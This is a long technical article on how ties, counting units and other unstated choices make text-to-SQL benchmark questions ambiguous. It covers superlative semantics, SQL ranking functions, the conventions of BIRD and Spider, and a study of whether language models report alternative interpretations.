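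The person who asked the question would be the best judge, but benchmark questions usually come from annotators who can no longer be consulted. Pourreza and Rafiei used a reasonable substitute, in which people judge separately, exchange reasons, and then judge again. This removes disagreements caused by a slip or an overlooked column. Four question-query pairs were still in dispute after the exchange, mainly because the questions were ambiguous or open to subjective interpretation. If two informed people still read a question differently after hearing each other's reasons, that is good evidence that the wording allows both interpretations, and a benchmark should treat the choice as open instead of having a third person decide.

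## What "the highest" asks for when rows tie

"The tallest superhero" implies that one hero is taller than all the others. If two heroes share the greatest height, nobody fits the phrase, and the asker was mistaken about the data. Linguists and philosophers have long argued about what such phrases mean when nothing fits them. Their work also points to a strict interpretation that neither superhero query computes.

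### When nobody fits the phrase

Bertrand Russell proposed the classic analysis of phrases like "the F" in 1905. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004) breaks his reading of "The F is G" into three claims: there is an F, at most one thing is F, and everything that is F is G. On this analysis, "The tallest hero is Alder" is false when Alder and Birch tie for tallest, because there isn't exactly one tallest hero.

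The philosopher P. F. Strawson held instead that the speaker takes it for granted that exactly one thing fits the description. If that is wrong, the speaker has said nothing true or false, as Ramachandran (2008) explains in *Descriptions and Presuppositions*. Renggli's team takes a similar view, that "the oldest person" has no proper answer in a tie.

Coppock and Beaver, in *A Superlative Argument for a Minimal Theory of Definiteness*, work from a definition of the superlative itself. In simplified form, x is the tallest if there is a height d that x reaches and nothing else under comparison reaches:

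there is a d such that tall(x, d), and for every y other than x, not tall(y, d)

At most one thing can meet this condition, and in a tie nothing does. Alder and Birch are both 410 centimetres tall, so neither reaches a height that the other doesn't, and neither is the tallest.

In Coppock and Beaver's example, each member of a choir gets two tickets to sell, and most of them, including Sally, sell both. We can correctly say that Sally sold the maximum number of tickets, but not that she sold the most tickets, because others sold just as many.

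The choir example separates two conditions that are easy to confuse. If h(x) is the height of hero x, they are:

taller than everyone else: h(x) > h(y) for every other hero y

nobody is taller: h(x) ≥ h(y) for every hero y

The condition with ≥ selects the maximisers, which are all the rows whose value equals the maximum. There is at least one as long as the table records some heights. The condition with > selects one hero or none. The two conditions agree when there is no tie, but in a tie they can give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. The answer to "Is Alder the tallest hero?" is yes with ≥ and no with >.

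Semanticists still disagree about the status of the strict condition. Bumford and Sharvit (2021) treat it as a presupposition, meaning that anyone who talks about "the highest grade" takes it for granted that one grade is higher than all the rest. But "Alder isn't the tallest, because Birch is just as tall" is ordinary English, and it is easier to explain if a tie makes "Alder is the tallest" false. The disagreement matters little for a data agent, since on either account no single hero is "the tallest" when there is a tie.

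Strictly, "the highest" assumes a single winner. Neither of the usual queries computes that meaning, because both still return at least one name in a tie. A strictly literal query would return no rows, which most people would take for missing data. Returning both names at least shows the asker that there was no single winner, while returning one name seems to confirm that there was. That is a good reason to prefer the longer answer, but it is based on what the asker needs to know, not on the grammar.

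With a plural noun, a question no longer implies a single winner, but it doesn't specify how many there are. *Best Regards*, a paper on plural comparison, starts from sentences such as "Mount Everest and K2 are the highest mountains" and includes a version that adds Kānchenjunga. The three mountains have different heights, so "the highest mountains" doesn't have to mean a tied group. Likewise, a question about "the tallest heroes" could ask for everyone tied for first or for the tallest few.

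### The highest among what?

A superlative also needs a set of things to compare, and the choice of set can create or remove a tie. *Comparative Superlatives* (Szabolcsi, 1986) describes two readings of "Who climbed the highest mountain?" On the absolute reading, the answer is whoever climbed Mount Everest. On the comparative reading, which later authors usually call relative, the answer is whoever climbed a higher mountain than anybody else did, even if that mountain is quite low.

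In *Superlative scope, comparison classes, and negative polarity*, Bumford and Sharvit (2019) give an example that is close to a database. John has visited Lincoln, Sue has visited Topeka, Mary has visited Austin and Bill has visited Dover. Which student visited the largest state capital? On the absolute reading the answer is nobody, because the largest state capital is Phoenix, which none of them visited. On the relative reading the answer is Mary, because Austin is the largest of the four capitals they visited.

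With a table of capitals and a table of visits, this query follows the absolute reading:

```sql
SELECT student
FROM visit JOIN capital USING (city)
WHERE population = (SELECT MAX(population) FROM capital)
```

For the relative reading, only the part in brackets changes, so that the maximum covers just the capitals that somebody visited:

```sql
SELECT student
FROM visit JOIN capital USING (city)
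WHERE population = (SELECT MAX(population)
                    FROM visit JOIN capital USING (city))
```

Whether there is a tie can depend on the reading. Bumford (2017), in *Split-scope definites*, points out that "the rabbit in the biggest hat" can identify a rabbit even if several hats tie for biggest, as long as one rabbit is in a bigger hat than any other rabbit is. In a database, joining the hats to the rabbits removes the empty hats, along with any tie among them.

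The question word helps determine what to compare. In Szabolcsi's examples, "Who got the fewest letters from Peter last year?" compares recipients, while "When did John get the fewest letters from Peter?" compares periods. She argues this is a matter of grammar, because context alone would let the comparison vary more freely. The question word is therefore a good guide to which column a query should group by.

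Ties also provide evidence about how the relative reading works. Bumford and Sharvit report that the relative reading of "John climbed the highest mountain" seems to exclude a tie between climbers, but allows John to win by climbing two equally high mountains. This fits a theory that compares the climbers. It fits less well with a theory that listeners narrow "the highest mountain" to the mountains that someone under discussion climbed, because the sentence should then be true if John and Mary both climbed the highest of those.

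In a table with one row per climb, two of John's climbs might tie for the highest. A query that keeps one row can return either climb, but the climber is John in both, so the tie matters only if the question asks for the mountain. If Mary climbed as high as John, the name also depends on which row the query keeps.

The linguist Irene Heim's analysis, which Bumford and Sharvit set out, gives each climber a set of heights. A person who has climbed a 3,000-metre mountain has also climbed one at least 2,000 metres high, so that person's set contains every height up to 3,000. The winner's set P has to contain every different set Q in the comparison class C:

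for every Q in C, if Q ≠ P, then Q ⊂ P

This formula mishandles ties. If John and Mary both reached 3,000 metres, their sets are identical, so the condition Q ≠ P excludes the comparison between them and both count as winners. Bumford and Sharvit discuss the same problem for "John laughed the loudest that anyone here laughed", which is false if Mary laughed just as loud. The fix is to keep John's entry separate from Mary's even when their values are equal. Ranking rows in a database involves a similar choice between counting the rows above a given row and counting the distinct values above it.

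### Four versions of the top four

Six students, A to F, score 9, 9, 8, 7, 7 and 5, and someone asks for the top four. The answer depends on how ties affect rank. Let v(r) be the score in row r. There are two standard definitions:

competition rank of r = 1 + the number of rows s with v(s) > v(r)

dense rank of r = 1 + the number of distinct scores greater than v(r)

Competition rank is familiar from sport, where if two runners tie for first, nobody is second. Dense rank has no such gaps. A third useful number is the count of rows that score at least as high as r, including r.

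| Student | Score | Position in sorted list | Competition rank | Dense rank | Rows scoring at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 7 | 4 or 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 7 | 4 or 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| F | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Keeping the rows with a number of 4 or less gives a different answer for each of the last four columns:

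| Rule | Students returned |
|---|---|
| Keep four rows of the sorted list | A, B, C and either D or E |
| Keep competition ranks up to 4 | A, B, C, D, E |
| Keep dense ranks up to 4 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| Leave out a tied group that does not fit | A, B, C |

All four rules have sensible uses. A teacher with exactly four prizes has to pick four students, and needs some way to choose between D and E. Competition rank fits a contest where everyone who finishes fourth or better advances. Dense rank fits a question about who achieved one of the four best distinct scores. Leaving out the tied group makes sense when there are at most four places and no fair way to choose between D and E.

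A row's dense rank is never greater than its competition rank, because there can't be more distinct scores above a row than rows above it. Its competition rank is never greater than its position in the sorted list, because every higher-scoring row comes earlier. Its position is never greater than the number of rows scoring at least as high. The lists therefore nest for any cutoff. With a cutoff of four, everyone on the list that leaves out a tied group is also on the list of exactly four, everyone on that list has a competition rank of 4 or less, and everyone with such a rank also has a dense rank of 4 or less.

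For the top three, every rule returns A, B and C, but dense rank also returns D and E. No tie crosses the cutoff between third and fourth place, but dense rank counts the two scores of 9 as one value, which makes 7 the third-highest value. A tie above the cutoff therefore affects dense rank even when it doesn't affect the other rules.

For the top one, competition rank and dense rank both return A and B, who share the highest score. Keeping one row returns either A or B. The rule that leaves out a tied group returns nobody, because two students score at least 9. That rule exactly matches Coppock and Beaver's strict condition and gives the literal meaning of "the highest" in the singular, although it looks the oddest of the rules for a top four.

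### The SQL for each list

Sorting and keeping four rows takes one short query:

```sql
SELECT name
FROM results
ORDER BY score DESC
LIMIT 4
```

The other lists need a window function, which calculates a number for each row from related rows without merging them. The inner query here gives each student a competition rank, and the outer one keeps ranks up to 4:

```sql
SELECT name
FROM (SELECT name,
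             RANK() OVER (ORDER BY score DESC) AS place
      FROM results) AS ranked
WHERE place <= 4
```

Replacing `RANK()` gives the other three lists:

| Function | Number it gives each row | Rows returned |
|---|---|---|
| `ROW_NUMBER()` | Position in the sorted list | 4 |
| `RANK()` | Competition rank | 5 |
| `DENSE_RANK()` | Dense rank | 6 |
| `COUNT(*)` | Rows scoring at least as high | 3 |

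*Window Functions*, in the official PostgreSQL documentation, calls rows with equal values in the `ORDER BY` columns "peers". It defines a row's rank as the row number of its first peer, or one plus the number of rows before that peer. `DENSE_RANK` in effect counts groups of peers.

`COUNT(*)` works here because, when a window has an `ORDER BY`, the count for a row runs by default from the first row through the last row tied with it. D and E therefore both get 5 and drop out. If the window stops at the current row instead, one of them gets 4 and stays in, and the query behaves like `ROW_NUMBER`.

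The SQL standard also has a shorter way to get the list by competition rank:

```sql
SELECT name
FROM results
ORDER BY score DESC
FETCH FIRST 4 ROWS WITH TIES
```

In *Support FETCH FIRST WITH TIES*, the note that accompanied PostgreSQL's version, Herrera writes that the clause adds any rows that compare equal to the last requested row. Here the fourth row has a score of 7, so the database returns both students with that score. The result always matches `RANK` with the same cutoff, because any row that ties with the fourth has at most three rows above it, and so a competition rank of at most 4, while any lower row has at least four above it and is excluded.

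`WITH TIES` compares rows on all the columns in the `ORDER BY`. If an author adds the student's name as a further sort column, D and E no longer tie, and the query returns four rows despite `WITH TIES`. Adding the name to the `ORDER BY` for `RANK` has the same effect.

Not every database system accepts this clause. Modern SQL's *fetch first … with ties* (2019) lists PostgreSQL as supporting it from version 13, and SQL Server has its own form, `SELECT TOP … WITH TIES`. SQLite, which BIRD and Spider use, has only `LIMIT`, so a query needs a window function or a comparison with the maximum to keep tied rows.

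Questions about a share of the rows, such as "the top third", are just as sensitive to ties. PostgreSQL's `NTILE(3)` divides the sorted rows into three groups as equal in size as possible. With six students, each group has two, so D and E, the students on 7, are split between the middle and bottom thirds. `CUME_DIST` instead divides the number of rows at or above a student by the total number of rows. This gives D and E the same value, but then no choice of cutoffs can produce three groups of equal size.

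### Why a limit over tied rows has no fixed result

`ORDER BY score DESC LIMIT 4` doesn't determine which of D and E to keep, and neither does the SQL standard. A thread on PostgreSQL's mailing list, *Unclear guarantees about sort order on …*, quotes the standard's 2003 edition, which describes the order of tied rows as "implementation-dependent". The order may therefore differ between database systems, and their makers don't have to document it. *WITH TIES clause*, a manual page for the SQL-writing library jOOQ, describes the equivalent case for five rows, where the sort doesn't determine which row is fifth if the fifth and sixth tie.

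In practice, the result depends on how the database finds the rows. It can read the whole table and sort it, or read an index, a separate structure that already holds the scores in order. The two methods may reach D and E in different orders, so adding an index, reloading the table or upgrading the software can change the answer without any change to the query or the data. If the database file doesn't change, the same query may return the same student for years, which makes the problem hard to notice.

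Without `ORDER BY`, all rows are effectively tied. Pourreza and Rafiei point out that two equivalent queries can return the same rows in different orders, so the first few rows of each may differ.

The notation a(D) for the result of an interpretation on a database assumed that there is just one result. If the interpretation is "any four students with no higher scorer left out", there are two correct lists. In general, if m rows tie at the cutoff and only j places remain for them, the number of correct lists is:

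m! ÷ (j! × (m − j)!)

If ten rows tie for the last three places, there are 120 possible lists. In their own tests, Xu and colleagues treat rows tied at a cutoff as interchangeable, so any of these lists counts as correct.

Sorting by another column can make the result predictable. `ORDER BY score DESC, name` always puts D before E, and it settles every tie as long as no two tied students share a name. But a predictable answer isn't necessarily a better one, because there is no reason to put D ahead of E unless the person asking wanted names in alphabetical order.

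### How ties appear and disappear

Whether two rows tie can depend on how a query calculates the values. Averages of 8.96 and 9.04 tie at 9.0 if the query rounds them before ranking, but not if it rounds them only for display.

Division can create many more ties. In SQLite and PostgreSQL, dividing one whole number by another drops the fraction, so 400 free meals divided by 500 pupils gives 0. If both columns hold whole numbers, every school where some pupils pay for their meals ties at 0. An author can avoid this by converting one column to decimals before dividing.

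Decimals cause the opposite problem, because computers store most of them only approximately. The sum of 0.1 and 0.2 is slightly greater than the stored value of 0.3. Two totals that should be equal can therefore differ, and a query that compares each row with the maximum returns only one of them.

Missing values can sort first. PostgreSQL treats them as larger than any number, so a query that sorts heroes from tallest to shortest begins with those of unknown height. These heroes tie, so `LIMIT 1` returns an arbitrary one. SQLite treats missing values as smaller than any number, so the problem affects queries for "the shortest hero" instead. `MAX` and `MIN` skip missing values, so the two superhero queries can return different results even when no recorded heights tie. PostgreSQL's `NULLS LAST` option, documented on the *SELECT* manual page, moves missing values to the end.

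Zeros need similar care. If a database records unknown heights as 0, all the heroes with unknown heights tie for shortest. In Szabolcsi's question about who got the fewest letters from Peter, people who got none have no row in a table of letters. An ordinary join leaves them out, and the answer may be one person with a single letter. A left join keeps them with a count of zero, and dozens may then tie for fewest.

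Storing numbers as text, like the lap times in the French Grand Prix question, also affects ties. "7" and "7.0" are equal as numbers but different as text, so comparing them as text misses the tie. Converting the text to numbers restores the tie but can add false ones, because SQLite converts text that doesn't start with a number, such as "n/a", to 0.

Grouping can hide a tie inside a single row. This query asks for a name next to a maximum without saying how the two relate:

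```sql
SELECT superhero_name, MAX(height_cm)
FROM superhero
```

Pourreza and Rafiei note that Oracle and Db2 reject queries that mix a summary with an ungrouped column in this way, while SQLite and MySQL allow them. However, current versions of MySQL reject them by default. SQLite takes the name from a row with the maximum height, which gives either Alder or Birch. Another of their examples, from Spider, groups a table by country and also selects the language. A country with several languages has several rows, but the result shows only one of its languages.

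Spider's training questions include a subtler case, a query that lists each district name once, in order of city area, and that PostgreSQL rejects. If two districts share a name but have different areas, the query doesn't specify which area decides the name's place in the list.

A join can repeat rows and move the cutoff. Suppose A belongs to two clubs, and a query joins the students' scores to a table of club members in which everyone else appears once. A's score now appears twice, so the list becomes 9, 9, 9, 8, 7, 7, 5. D and E have four rows above them, so their competition rank falls from 4 to 5 and they drop out of the top four. `LIMIT 4` returns A twice, then B and C, and there is no longer a tie at the cutoff, which makes the error harder to notice. Dense rank still includes all six students because the extra row adds no new score. Removing the duplicate after ranking leaves A, B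 and C but doesn't bring back D or E, so the query has to reduce the table to one row per student before ranking them.

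## How Spider and BIRD settle ties and counts without saying so

A reference query for "Who is the tallest superhero?" can either sort the heroes by height or compare each height with the maximum, and the question favours neither. BIRD and Spider nearly always sort and keep one row. Such a choice is a convention when a group of authors makes it regularly without stating it in the question.

Spider's convention probably grew out of the rules for its annotators. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Spider*, explain that several acceptable queries often give the same result for a question, and that models learn less well if similar questions have very different queries. They therefore told all annotators to use the same pattern when several equivalent ones were possible. Sorting and keeping the first row looks equivalent to comparing with the maximum if one isn't thinking about ties. The annotators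 also had to cover a list of SQL features for each database, including `ORDER BY` and `LIMIT`, and a superlative question is an easy way to use both.

Yu's team excluded ambiguous questions, by which they meant questions that leave unclear which columns to return or which conditions to apply. Their example is "What is the most popular class at University X?", since popularity could mean ratings or enrolment. They preferred to ask for the name of the class "which the largest number of students are taking". This wording specifies the measure, but two classes can still tie for the largest enrolment.

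Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, give another reason for the convention. Models were poor at writing SQL in 2018, so Spider favoured short queries, which are easier to learn. Zhong's team checked 240 of Spider's reference queries by showing people a question, a very small invented database and the results of several candidate queries, and asking which result was right. For "Who is the youngest person?", Spider's query returns only one person, but people preferred the result that included everyone with the lowest age.

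The method helps because a person looking at a small table that contains a tie has to decide how to handle it, while an annotator working with the real data may never notice a tie. Zhong and colleagues count Spider's query among the annotation errors they found. That judgment is slightly too strong, because people can prefer the longer answer without thinking that the question rules out the shorter one.

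### How many queries a tie could affect

Pourreza and Rafiei counted the reference queries whose form allows ties to affect the result. Most use `LIMIT 1` or a larger limit. Some select a column that they neither group by nor summarise, and a few remove duplicates and then sort by a column that they don't return. The researchers found these last two kinds by moving the databases to PostgreSQL, which rejects such queries, and noting which ones failed. The table gives their counts for the development sets, including that of Spider-DK, a variant of Spider whose questions need more domain knowledge.

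| Form of the reference query | BIRD | Spider | Spider-DK |
|---|---|---|---|
| `LIMIT 1` | 255 | 171 | 94 |
| `LIMIT` with a larger number | 42 | 10 | 2 |
| Column neither grouped nor summarised | 20 | 51 | 30 |
| Sorting by a column not returned | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 321 | 234 | 128 |
| Share of development questions | 21% | 23% | 24% |

The share is about 18% in the training sets of BIRD and Spider. All these figures include any query that could be affected by a tie, even if no rows in its database tie and even if the question's wording makes clear that one row is enough.

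Pourreza and Rafiei rewrote the reference queries to see how much ties and missing `GROUP BY` columns affect scores. They replaced each `LIMIT 1` with a comparison to the maximum or minimum, which returns every tied row, and added the missing columns to `GROUP BY`. They left larger limits alone because those were harder to rewrite. Then they scored the rewritten queries against the originals, as if a model had written them.

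| Benchmark | Queries rewritten | Execution accuracy of the whole set | Queries with a changed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 206 | 92.3% | about 80 |
| Spider-DK | 112 | 95% | about 27 |
| BIRD | 252 | 96.87% | about 48 |

The last column follows from the accuracies, because a query that nobody rewrote always matches itself. For BIRD, 3.13% of roughly 1,530 questions is 48, so about four in five of the rewritten queries still returned the original result. Exact match fell much further, to 81.6% on Spider.

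Spider's results changed more often, in about 39% of the rewritten queries. One likely reason is that Spider's scoring runs each query on several databases, which gives ties more chances to appear. Another is that more of its rewritten queries had a `GROUP BY` problem. Adding a column to the `GROUP BY` clause can split one row into several even if nothing ties for first place, so ties can't account for the whole drop to 92.3%.

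Pourreza and Rafiei treat these accuracies as a loose upper limit on what a model can score. The limit applies to a model that understands every question and always returns all tied rows. A model that has learned to write `LIMIT 1` could score above 92.3% on Spider, even though it would sometimes give users one name when several share first place.

### Why exposure seldom changes the answer

Rewriting a `LIMIT 1` query changes its result only if rows tie for first place. One Spider question asks for the stadium with the highest value in the `average` column, and Spider's test scripts accept both the original query and the rewritten one. Pourreza and Rafiei take this as a sign that the test data contain few ties.

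How often the top value is shared depends on what the question measures. Suppose that each of n rows is equally likely to have any of k values, independently of the others. The chance that one row is alone at the top is:

(n/k) × [(0/k)<sup>n−1</sup> + (1/k)<sup>n−1</sup> + … + ((k−1)/k)<sup>n−1</sup>]

If ten rows each take one of ten equally likely values at random, there is a tie for first place 43% of the time. With a thousand possible values, this falls to 0.5%. Real data isn't spread so evenly, but small counts still often tie at the top, while populations and exact prices rarely do.

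Such a tie can be large, as in Spider's film-rental database. One test request that Xu and colleagues wrote for it is for the top ten films by number of copies in stock. A plain limit returns ten films, but including every film tied with the tenth returns 72. BIRD's questions also rank things by small counts. In a copy of its development set that the Hugging Face user 1sf posted, one question is which carcinogenic molecule "has the most double bonds", and the reference query counts the bonds, sorts the molecules and keeps one.

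Xu and colleagues found that the answer changes in about a quarter of BIRD's open tie questions. That is close to the one in five implied by the earlier rewriting of BIRD, although the two studies used different sets of queries. The difference can be large. When a question asks for the cards in the Coldsnap set "with the highest converted mana cost", the reference returns one card, but 12 share the top value.

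### Two older datasets that keep every tied row

Xu's team also examined which interpretation the references follow in the training and development sets of both benchmarks. Of the references for 3,223 questions that leave the treatment of ties open, 2,826 return one row and 397 (12.3%) return every tied row.

Whether a reference returns one row or every tied row depends heavily on who wrote the question. References written for BIRD and Spider themselves return one row in over 90% of cases. But Spider's training set also includes 1,659 questions that Yu and colleagues took from six older datasets. In two of these, Geo (about US geography) and Restaurants, Xu and colleagues found that only 21 of 247 references return one row. The other 226 make up more than half of the 397 references that return every tied row. Without these two datasets, under 6% of references would return every tied row.

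Yu's team describe the imported questions as following Spider's annotation rules, but the rules evidently didn't make the treatment of ties uniform. The difference may come from how the older datasets' authors preferred to write SQL. Yu and colleagues list 247 distinct queries for Geo, of which 167 contain a nested query and 20 use `ORDER BY`. The Restaurants queries never use `ORDER BY`. In Spider, more queries sort (1,335) than nest (844). Authors nest queries for many reasons, but an author who finds the maximum in a nested query gets every tied row, whether or not they have thought about ties.

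The imported questions are in the training set, so they don't directly affect a model's score on Spider's test, but a model trained on Spider is trained on similar questions answered in two ways. Xu and colleagues point out that each group of authors keeps its convention in both training and development data. Training examples placed in a model's prompt can therefore show which convention to use, although current models don't always follow it.

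### Counting accounts or transactions

Ties are one of two choices on which the author groups clearly disagree. The other is what to count after a join. A BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction in which the partner's bank is AB. In simplified form, its reference works like this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(account_id)
FROM account JOIN trans USING (account_id)
WHERE region = 'north Bohemia' AND bank = 'AB'
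```

The join produces one row per transaction, so an account with 40 matching transactions adds 40 to the count. The reference query returns 2,260, while `COUNT(DISTINCT account_id)` returns 55, so the reference counts each of these accounts about 41 times on average.

Xu and colleagues found 2,758 questions that ask for a count over a join without a word such as "distinct" to specify what to count. The reference queries count joined rows for 2,521 of these questions and distinct items for the other 237 (8.6%). Most of BIRD's reference queries count joined rows, but all 39 for the questions that Spider imported from three older datasets (Academic, IMDB and Yelp) count distinct items.

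BIRD's counting convention is much harder to defend than its tie convention. Someone who asks for the tallest superhero may be content with one name, but someone who asks how many accounts there are doesn't want the number of transactions. The North Bohemia question has only one sensible answer, 55, so its reference looks faulty. A similar question asks how many people with a normal level of a liver enzyme are male. The two researchers who checked the test questions accepted both the reference's count of 1,924 lab records and the count of 45 patients, although the question asks about people.

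A convention can also be nearly universal and still produce the wrong list. Spider includes a request for each singer's name and number of concerts. The reference query uses an inner join, which leaves out singers with no concerts, and Zhong and colleagues class this as an error. Yet among the 12,467 reference queries whose handling of unmatched rows Xu's team could check, only five depart from the usual treatment. This agreement may show only that benchmark authors used the default join.

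### How firm the counts are

Xu's team ran 664 open BIRD questions under two interpretations, and the answer changed for 156 of them, or about one in ten of all the development questions. Counting choices changed the answer most, often by more than half its value. Choices about join type and missing values changed about one answer in ten.

A program parsed each reference query, using the database's keys and column types, to see which interpretation the query followed. It then searched the question and any evidence for words that would settle the choice, and counted the question as open if it found none. A review of the 1,259 references that seemed to follow the less common interpretation removed 540. In some of these, the wording did settle the choice, as in "list the students with the highest", and in others the join could not repeat the things being counted.

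Xu and colleagues call their counts lower bounds, mainly because the program recognises only one SQL form of each choice. They tested it on 85 choices already known from model failures, and it found 50. These included every tie and 27 of 34 counting choices, but none of the choices about the level at which to average or rank.

The 12.3% for ties is probably also low because the review removed unsuitable questions only from the less common side, where the reference returns every tied row. The 2,826 references that return one row therefore still include some for questions whose wording makes clear which rows to return. Across all types of choice, the review removed 43% of the questions it examined. If it had also removed 43% of those 2,826, references that return every tied row would make up about 20% of the remaining total.

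But the same gap can make the totals too high, because some of the 2,826 questions and some of the 664 may not be open. Two of the researchers accepted both interpretations for 79 questions, about 5% of BIRD's development set and half the share that the 156 questions suggest. So 5% is the safer estimate of the share of questions where such a choice is open and changes the answer, though the true share could be higher because the program misses some cases.

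### Revisions of BIRD since 2023

BIRD's team has known about the tie problem since the benchmark's first year. In a July 2023 notice on the project's website, they wrote that they now took ties caused by `LIMIT 1` into account, and that queries with and without the tied rows were both "valid at this time". The notice doesn't explain how a comparison with one stored result could accept both queries when their results differ. In 2026, BIRD's scoring of the superhero question still accepted only one.

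BIRD's development set has changed at least twice. In September 2023 the team released a cleaner version after checking every question, and GPT-4's score rose from 46.35% to 49.15%. Five PhD researchers led another revision in November 2025, with help from engineers and master's students. The revised set, which has about 1,530 questions, is in BIRD's official collection on Hugging Face. BIRD's release notes give no general rule for ties. The team plans to add a leaderboard setting in which models can ask for clarification.

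Pourreza and Rafiei's figures predate the 2025 revision, so the number of exposed queries may have changed. Xu and colleagues published a year after the revision but don't say which release they used, so their 156 questions may include some that BIRD's team had already reworded.

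## How models settle an open choice in a single answer

Xu and colleagues gave the four models from the superhero example the film question, which asks for the average rental price per day for each film rating. Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet and OpenAI's Sol and Luna all averaged the films' daily prices. Sonnet and Luna mentioned that the question left the method open, but only Sonnet also gave a query for the other method, which divides the average price by the average rental period.

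A benchmark with one reference answer would give all four models the same mark and couldn't show why three of them left out the second method. They may have been unable to write the query, or they may have been able to write it but stopped after one answer. The difference matters because a stronger model may write harder queries without being more likely to tell the user about a choice.

### Three requests that differ in one phrase

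Xu's team built a system called SpecBridge that produces requests in sets of three. Within a set, the requests are the same except for one phrase. In the film set, the three phrases are:

- "the average of each film's daily price", which asks for interpretation A
- "average price divided by average duration", which asks for interpretation B
- "average rental price per day", which leaves the choice open

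Each set has one reference query for A and one for B, and the two return different results on the set's database. The model gets all three requests with the same prompt, which calls for one main query, a short statement of any important assumption that the request doesn't settle, and up to two alternative queries for other interpretations that the request supports.

A program runs the queries and compares the results with those of A and B. A fifth model, Claude Opus 5.5, judges whether the explanation says that the choice is open, without knowing which model wrote it. The three responses together give a diagnosis:

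| Request for A | Request for B | Open request | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns A | Returns B | Returns A and B | The model reports both interpretations |
| Returns A | Returns B | Returns only A | The model can compute B but fails to report it |
| Returns A | Returns a wrong result | Returns only A | The model can't compute B |
| Returns A and offers B as well | Any | Any | False alarm, because the wording settles the choice |

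For its specific requests, SpecBridge composes new queries of three to six steps on existing databases, because BIRD and Spider questions often leave something else unstated, and a wrong answer could come from the wording. A program describes each new query exactly in words. Opus proposes a change to one calculation and writes the three requests from a plan that lists what they must share.

232 sets remained after checks by code, Opus and Sonnet, and a review by two of the researchers. The team then dropped the types of choice on which benchmark references almost never differ, leaving 204 sets on 12 databases. Of these, 61 concern the aggregation level, 47 the counting unit, 42 a cutoff value, 29 missing values, 24 ties and one a negation.

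Claude models wrote and checked the requests, which might have given the other Claude models an advantage. To test this, the team had Sol rewrite the open requests in 60 randomly chosen sets. No model's rate of returning both interpretations changed significantly. A sample of 60 sets could miss a modest effect, but a large one is unlikely.

A bigger difference from ordinary use is that these requests are unusually complete. One is for the top ten bank districts by share of accounts, and it specifies the columns, the order and that values should not be rounded. Dörschner's students often left out such details. A person's question may also leave several choices open at once, while each SpecBridge set tests only one.

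### How often the models gave both answers

All four models handled specific requests well, answering 80–98% correctly. They differed much more on the open requests. Among the sets where a model got both specific requests right, Sonnet returned both interpretations in 58%, Sol in 48%, Haiku in 31% and Luna in 15%.

Models can usually write the query for an interpretation they leave out. In 72–94% of the sets where a model left one out, it computed that interpretation correctly when asked for it alone. The team's own remedy relies on this ability and answers each interpretation in a separate call.

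The models named the choice in 38–70% of all 204 sets. Even when a model named the choice and could compute both interpretations, it returned only one answer in 10–65% of such sets, and Luna had the highest rate. In these cases, the user at least learns that there was a choice. The most common outcome for Haiku and Luna was to choose one interpretation without telling the user, although they could compute both. This was the second most common outcome for Sonnet and Sol.

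These results are poor, given that the models were explicitly told to report assumptions and alternatives. An assistant without such instructions may well report less. When a model did state its interpretation, it matched the model's query in 99–100% of responses.

The models were not overly cautious either. On the specific requests, no model offered the other interpretation as an alternative, and each model called a settled choice open at most once in 204 responses. Sonnet did so once, on a request that said to drop any districts tied with the tenth.

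A user would often struggle to spot a silent choice from the result. In 106 of the 204 sets, the two interpretations return the same rows with different values, so the list of names or categories looks the same either way. In the other 98, they return different rows.

The table shows how the models handled four of the open requests. "Named" means the model gave one interpretation and said that the choice was open.

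| Open request, shortened | What it leaves open | Haiku | Sonnet | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten bank districts by share of accounts | Ten districts, or 12 with ties | Silent | Named | Silent | Silent |
| Number of attendees for each event status | Attendance entries or different members (297 or 30 for one status) | Silent | Both | Silent | Silent |
| Drivers with the most qualifying entries relative to the average driver | Whether the average includes drivers who never qualified | Silent | Both | Both | Both |
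| Average amount of large standing orders, with a cutoff of 2,802 | Whether to include orders of exactly 2,802 | Both | Both | Both | Both |

### Why ties did so badly

Ties were among the cases the models handled worst. Sonnet, the best model overall, returned both interpretations in 68% of the sets about aggregation level and 43% of those about the counting unit, but in only one of the 22 tie sets it could compute. No model did so in more than one tie set.

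Xu and colleagues suggest that models overlook ties and counting units because these choices arise in the SQL and the request doesn't mention them. For example, `LIMIT 10` cuts through a tied group, and `COUNT` over a join counts repeated rows. The results for cutoffs fit this explanation. Nearly all of those requests give a number "as the cutoff" without saying whether the number itself qualifies, and that wording draws attention to the omission. The models returned both versions of the answer in 115 of the 159 cases where they could compute them. Cutoffs make up a fifth of the sets, so they also raise the overall rates.

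The number in the request may also matter. The tie sets that the team published as examples all ask for a "top 10", which seems to settle how many rows to return. For the film inventory question, the alternative is a list of 72. The two researchers who reviewed the sets accepted both interpretations, but a model can reasonably treat "10" as an instruction. The result is therefore weaker evidence about questions that give no number, such as "Who is the tallest superhero?"

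Sonnet sometimes noticed the tie. In the bank example and two others, it mentioned the choice but returned only one list. Since the models couldn't see the data, a short note about possible ties may be a sensible response, although the scoring gives it no credit for a second answer.

The scoring is also limited, particularly for ties, because it recognises only two interpretations. A model would get no credit for reporting a third valid one, such as leaving out the whole tied group or using a second criterion to choose among its members. Xu and colleagues therefore treat their figures as conservative, since a model that returns A and B may still have missed another valid answer.

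### Other questions, repeated answers and access to the data

The same gap appears on AMBROSIA, a benchmark of human-written questions. It pairs each ambiguous question with a clear version for every interpretation, so the test works in much the same way. Xu's team gave each model 120 ambiguous questions. When given the clear versions, the models could compute 49–66% of the interpretations they had missed. Even when a model answered every clear version of a question correctly, it returned all the interpretations of the ambiguous question in only 12–28% of cases.

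A third to a half of the misses on AMBROSIA reflect an inability to compute, a larger share than on the generated sets. This may be because a program described the generated queries in full before a model put them into ordinary English, while AMBROSIA's clear versions can still be hard to translate into SQL. The failure to report remains common on both.

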